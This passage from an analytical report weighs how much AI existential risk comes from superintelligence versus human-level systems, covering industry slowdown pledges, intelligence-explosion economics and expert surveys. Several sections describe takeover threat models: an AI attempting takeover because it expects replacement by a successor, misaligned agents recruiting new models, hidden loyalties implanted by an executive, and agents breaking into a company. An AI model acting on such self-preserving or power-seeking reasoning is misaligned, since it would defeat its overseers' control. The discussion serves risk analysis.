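He also acknowledges that Anthropic has more influence when it is ahead, but that staying ahead speeds up the whole industry. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks the first race does not make up for the second, because he considers even the best current practices woefully inadequate.

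### From agreement to enforcement

Most leading developers now say they would prefer a slower race. In July, more than 1,000 technology workers, including Amodei, asked the American government to support a coordinated slowdown. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes their letter as a call to prepare for a possible slowdown. On 12 September, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed slower development, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

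The race model would lead us to expect this from teams that would all do better in a careful race but can't safely slow down alone. But endorsing a slowdown is easy. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to carrying one out.

Amodei's September plan has three steps, and Anthropic could take only the first on its own. That step is to give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, so they can check whether the company keeps its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government help, probably because competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back products. The third step is coordination with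 authoritarian states.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026), the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. In the race model, the main weakness of a promise is that a company can secretly break it, and an auditor could make that harder. But because the accord is voluntary, a company caught cheating can still leave.

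Competition also makes it harder for evaluators to check AI systems. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have given evaluators some access but not the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Evaluators may need to see the same secrets that give a company its lead.

In its 30 November statement, OpenAI complained that it often makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. It called for shared standards requiring developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new level of capability. To help set those levels, it published its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

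The race model gives a reason to be cautious about this, because a company that learns how close its rivals are may take more risks. Information about safety is different, because if every developer could see that the others were keeping their precautions, each would have less reason to abandon its own. OpenAI's figures could support an agreement to slow down, but if no agreement follows, competitors may mainly use them to judge how fast they must work to keep up.

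An American agreement would also leave out China. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they warn that the United States could provoke the race it fears. A government that thinks it is about to lose a race will cut corners whether or not it is right, so a false belief about a rival can do as much damage as a true one. The two countries have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which may help them avoid misunderstandings after an accident but doesn't commit either of them to slow down.

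## Does most of the risk still depend on superintelligence?

A six-week delay like Anthropic's matters much more if the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence is a few months than if it is decades. Some of the people most afraid of AI expect a short gap. One objection to the subject of this report is that the dangers particular to human-level AI would then hardly have time to matter.

### The brief-stage objection

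Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), don't think today's chatbots could kill everyone. They write in *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?* that they worry about forthcoming advances. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from the same website, they expect smarter-than-human AI to kill people "with very high probability" unless governments intervene.

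Soares doesn't think it matters much which weapon such a system would use. In a September 2026 CNN story carried by Scripps News, he says he is worried about AI that "can start from almost nothing and wind up with its own nukes", not AI that takes people's nuclear weapons. He also doesn't think an AI would have to hate anyone to kill people. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect.

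Someone who agrees with them could argue against worrying about weaker systems as follows:

1. Human-level AI can do AI research.
2. Developers can run many copies of it day and night, so research becomes much faster.
3. Superintelligence follows within months or a few years.
4. Most other routes to an existential catastrophe take longer than that, or superintelligence would undo their results.
5. Nearly all the existential risk therefore comes from superintelligence.

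*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. The paper sorts expert opinion into three camps. One expects whoever builds superintelligence first to dominate everyone else, a second expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence, and a third expects AI to replace much human work without causing extinction. None of the three clearly fits someone who thinks weaker systems could end humanity, although the second includes people who expect humanity to hand over control gradually.

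How long human-level AI exists before superintelligence matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that human-level AI carries a 1% existential risk each year until superintelligence arrives and adds a one-time risk.

| Length of the human-level stage | Risk from superintelligence | Share of the total risk that comes from the human-level stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30% | 3% |
| 20 years | 30% | 43% |
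| 1 year | 3% | 25% |
| 20 years | 3% | 88% |

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore don't have to show that weaker systems are harmless. If superintelligence is very likely to kill everyone, a short earlier stage can add only a little to the total risk. But someone who expects superintelligence to be fairly safe should take the earlier stage seriously even if it lasts only a year.

The best reply to the objection is that the two risks are connected. Suppose a chief executive gives human-level AI a hidden loyalty and that AI then trains the first superintelligence, or misaligned agents inside a company recruit each new model as it appears, as in Cotra's scenario. In both cases a superintelligence might complete the takeover, but people would have had to prevent it earlier, when the systems were less capable. This reply holds even if the stage before superintelligence lasts only a few months.

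Weaker systems would also still exist after the first superintelligence was built. Its owner might keep it secret or charge a high price for it, while everyone else used older models. A cult that had downloaded one of those models would be as dangerous as before, unless the superintelligence or its owner stopped it.

### Could AI learn to take power first?

The objection also assumes that AI will become good at building AI before it becomes good at gaining power. Alex Mennen (2017) questions this order in *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*. AI starts an intelligence explosion when it is sufficiently better than human researchers at creating AI. It gains a decisive strategic advantage when it is sufficiently better than humanity at shaping the world to suit its goals. If AI reached the second threshold first, it could take over without an explosion.

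Mennen claims only that this is plausible. Some tasks are much harder for machines than for people, and in 2017 AI could do hardly any AI research, so he thought AI research might be one of the hardest. A system that was superhuman in a few fields, but not vastly so, might notice a route to power that people would never think of. Or it might be better at some other kind of engineering and build machines that outcompeted people, if it could get the materials.

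Events since 2017 are evidence against this order. Programming is now one of the things AI does best, while robots and long-term judgement lag behind. Companies also have strong reasons to train models to do AI research, because it speeds up their own work, and no comparable reason to train them to overthrow governments. Hacking is a partial exception because models have improved at it very quickly, but controlling a country would take much more than breaking into a network.

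Mennen's other argument holds up better today. An AI system that could build a more capable successor might choose not to, because it might not know how to give the successor its own goals. Mennen thinks this is unlikely to stop a system that has an explicit description of what it wants, but language models, like people, don't have one. A system without one would face the same alignment problem as its developers.

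The system's reluctance to build a successor wouldn't stop the developers from building one themselves. If the system expected a replacement with different goals, it would gain little by waiting, and Carlsmith's conditions for a rational takeover suggest it might then attempt one even with poor odds. Mennen's obstacle could therefore lead to takeover attempts before an intelligence explosion, though most would probably fail.

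Mennen expects takeovers without an intelligence explosion to be generally easier to prevent. The AI would have a smaller advantage over people, so trying to contain it would be more worthwhile than trying to contain a superintelligence, which he considers "pretty much hopeless". The AI's abilities would also grow more slowly, giving people more warning and more chances to correct it. If its goals differed slightly from what people intended, it would be less able to exploit the difference.

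A slower process would probably also involve more AI systems. Several might gain a decisive advantage over humanity without any gaining one over the others. Mennen added this point after a commenter argued that if progress stalled near human level, companies would sell AI systems around the world for many purposes. The commenter also thought people might keep up for a time by enhancing their own intelligence.

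These are good reasons to expect a weaker AI system to fail if it tries to seize power on its own. They are much less relevant when the danger comes from people. Containing an AI system doesn't help if the president who wants to misuse it also legally owns it. People may also recognise a slow loss of control for decades without agreeing to reverse it.

Mennen concludes that work done far in advance should concentrate on intelligence explosions, because people could deal with the slower dangers at the last minute. That was sensible advice in 2017. It is less persuasive now that AI agents have worked together to break into a real company, because there may be little time left before the slower dangers become urgent.

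### How quickly can AI improve AI?

How long the stage lasts depends largely on how much AI speeds up AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it.

An increase like that suggests a short stage, although the share of work that AI leads does not measure the speed of research. If Claude had finished its 26% instantly and everything else had taken as long as before, research would have been only about 1.35 times as fast. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at nearly twice its earlier pace. That figure is higher presumably because AI also speeds up the work that people lead.

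An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner, so fast research alone isn't enough. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added researchers or computers. Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computation needed to train an AI system of a given ability falls. On one simple measure, the training computation needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold in seven years.

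A gain in efficiency affects later research in two ways. It changes how hard the next discovery is, often for the worse, because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. It also produces more capable models, which can help with the research. Progress accelerates by itself if

a + (b × c) > 1

A 1% gain in efficiency directly changes the rate of discovery by a% and raises AI capabilities by b%. Each 1% rise in capabilities raises the rate of discovery by c%.

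Suppose a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.8. The total is 0.8, so growth gradually slows unless the company adds people or computers. If AI becomes more useful in research and c rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates by itself. These numbers are invented, but they show why complete automation isn't enough. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. In this model they might not, if good ideas became too hard to find.

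Shortages could also lower the value of c after an acceleration had begun. AI researchers might have to wait for computers to run their experiments, run out of good data, or need people to decide which ideas are worth testing.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close the world is to this threshold, using an index that combines many AI benchmarks. They calculate that to reach the threshold, a one-point rise on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Even at 9%, a ten-point rise would multiply productivity by about 2.4, compared with about 4 at the threshold. They describe the calculation as rough and say the figure has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

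Even if AI doesn't accelerate its own development, superintelligence could still arrive quickly because companies are adding computers and researchers. Conversely, AI-driven acceleration might improve only the narrow skills that AI research requires, which Cunningham and colleagues distinguish from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. A system could become brilliant at designing training runs but stay mediocre at diplomacy or running a factory. It would be extremely capable without being a superintelligence, and the supposedly brief period before superintelligence would continue.

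How long the stage before superintelligence lasts also depends on how superintelligence is defined. It would last longer under DeepMind's 2026 definition than under the company's much less demanding one from 2023.

### Sceptics of the whole idea

Other critics doubt that superintelligence is coming at all. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but which they still count as "normal" technologies. In his slides, Narayanan separates inventing a method, such as the language model, from building products that use it, such as an AI code editor. People then have to adopt the products and adapt to them, and a model's test scores don't show whether a product will be useful.

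Narayanan and Kapoor's view conflicts with the brief-stage objection. If they are right, AI short of superintelligence will be around for a long time, and its dangers will be the ones that matter. But societies will also have longer to adapt, so the dangers might be manageable.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that people can make AI safe enough by controlling it without aligning it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that it must therefore resemble earlier technologies.

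The best reply may be that slow adoption protects against only some of the dangers. A hospital may take years to approve new software, but a criminal doesn't need anyone's approval, and an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready. Slow adoption also doesn't protect against gradual disempowerment, which consists of institutions adopting AI one after another.

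Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked as a safety engineer at OpenAI and is now the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, made a different complaint to CNN: a scientific claim must be open to disproof, or it resembles a religious argument. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, likewise wants a chain of physical evidence before governments make policy. He points out that instructions for chemical weapons are on the internet, yet such weapons are rare because governments control the materials.

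Soares's position is especially vulnerable to this criticism. If a superintelligence would use methods that nobody can imagine, no list of failed methods could prove him wrong. He could reply that a chess player can confidently predict losing to Stockfish without predicting its moves. That is a fair answer, but the chess player has thousands of past games as evidence, while nobody has seen a superintelligence.

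People who worry about weaker systems can answer Khlaaf more directly, because they can test many of the steps that would have to come before human extinction, though not extinction itself. A laboratory trial found little sign that mid-2025 models helped novices produce a virus, and RAND could check its extinction scenarios against the number of warheads in the world. If such tests keep failing to find the necessary abilities, these routes to extinction become less believable.

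Khlaaf also notes that nuclear facilities are physically separate from the public internet, and that somebody had to carry the Stuxnet worm into an Iranian facility on a USB drive. The separation makes an attack harder, but an attacker can get past it with human help, as happened with Stuxnet.

Two of MIT Technology Review's AI journalists disagreed in September 2026 when readers asked whether AI could kill everyone. In *AIは人類を滅ぼすのか？* (2026), the Japanese edition of *Could AI really kill us all? Your questions, answered*, Grace Huckins considers it unlikely but takes the possibility seriously because pessimists' predictions about AI's abilities and alignment have been disturbingly accurate in recent years. She accepts that this doesn't make their worst predictions true. It is weak evidence for them, since someone can correctly predict how the next model will behave and still be wrong about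 human extinction.

Her colleague Will Douglas Heaven answers no. According to Halk TV's *Yapay zekâ gerçekten hepimizi mahvedebilir mi?*, a Turkish version of the article, he thinks the extinction stories have no connection with what the technology can do or where it is heading. But he thinks an attack on vital infrastructure by a swarm of AI agents has become less far-fetched. The best reply is that people disagree about where AI is heading. His answer also covers only extinction, so someone could accept it and still fear a permanent dictatorship or a gradual loss of control.

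Heaven worries that these stories distract people from more urgent problems. Lennard (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, saying that people overlook data centres and AI weapons, among other things, while technology executives get rich. Ball (2026) calls AI extinction a story the industry has imposed, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*.

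The companies benefit when people think their products are powerful. But Huckins doubts that this explains the warnings, because telling people that an already unpopular product might kill them is terrible publicity. The idea that AI might kill people is also much older than the companies. Attention to weaker systems distracts less from existing harms than attention to superintelligence does, because armed drones, surveillance and job losses are already harming people and are also early steps on some routes to an existential catastrophe.

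### What do the surveys measure?

More facts about present AI systems may not settle these arguments. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The disagreements were mainly about forecasts and about what would cause what, and seldom about current facts.

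The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, both guests on the same podcast, disagreed about how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from its failures. Both questions affect how much of the risk depends on superintelligence. If progress is slow, weaker systems have longer to do harm, but people also have a better chance of correcting them. However, guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of experts.

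*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) describes several arguments that don't require AI to be more intelligent than people. Events might move too fast for people to control, AI might speed up the invention of dangerous technologies, or competition might lead everyone to an outcome that nobody wanted. Two others are that AI will dominate us as we dominate other animals, and that we will leave most decisions to it because it makes them better. Both explicitly assume that AI will be superior to people. The number of arguments of each kind doesn't show which kind of risk is more likely, because many of them describe the same events in different ways.

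In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed people who worked on AI safety and governance. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely various scenarios were to have caused it, including a hostile superintelligence, a slower loss of control, war and deliberate misuse. No scenario was clearly the most likely, and the respondents disagreed widely. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is better evidence that experts were already divided in 2021 than of what they believe now.

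Most later surveys have asked for a single total. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%. Other respondents were asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so the wording evidently affected the answers, perhaps because a named cause is easier to imagine. Subtracting one survey result from another is therefore a poor way to estimate how much risk comes from weaker systems.

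Grace and Young report that the median estimates of various expert groups often fall between 0.4% and 5%. They add that, as far as they know, none of these groups has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave some of the lowest estimates. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 2%, more than five times as high. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

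The probabilities in the news are even harder to interpret. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, had put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at 10%. In December 2024, he told the BBC that it was 10% to 20% within 30 years. He was talking about AI more intelligent than people, since he said humans would be like three-year-olds compared with it, but he did not say how much of the risk, if any, came from weaker systems.

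Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* reports estimates of 25% from Amodei, given in 2025, and more than 10% from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. The article discusses both loss of control and human misuse but doesn't say how much each contributes to these figures. TechCentral.ie's *So, we’re back to ‘AI killing us all’* quotes Hubinger as adding that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He was probably thinking mainly of superintelligence, but his estimate could also include the risk of an engineered plague.

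| Source | Probability | Outcome | Deadline | Kind of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2024 | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | 30 years | No separate figures |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | No separate figures |
| Hubinger, 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | No separate figures |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% (median) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None given | Any future AI |
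| Carlsmith, 2022 | More than 10% | Existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI | 2070 | APS systems, whether or not they are superintelligent |

Carlsmith's estimate is the most specific of these, but it doesn't separate superintelligence from weaker APS systems. A total of 10% could be 9.5% from superintelligence and 0.5% from everything else, or 5% from each. If governments successfully banned superintelligence, the remaining risk would be ten times as high in the second case as in the first. A survey could investigate this by asking how likely an existential catastrophe would be if nobody ever built a superintelligence.
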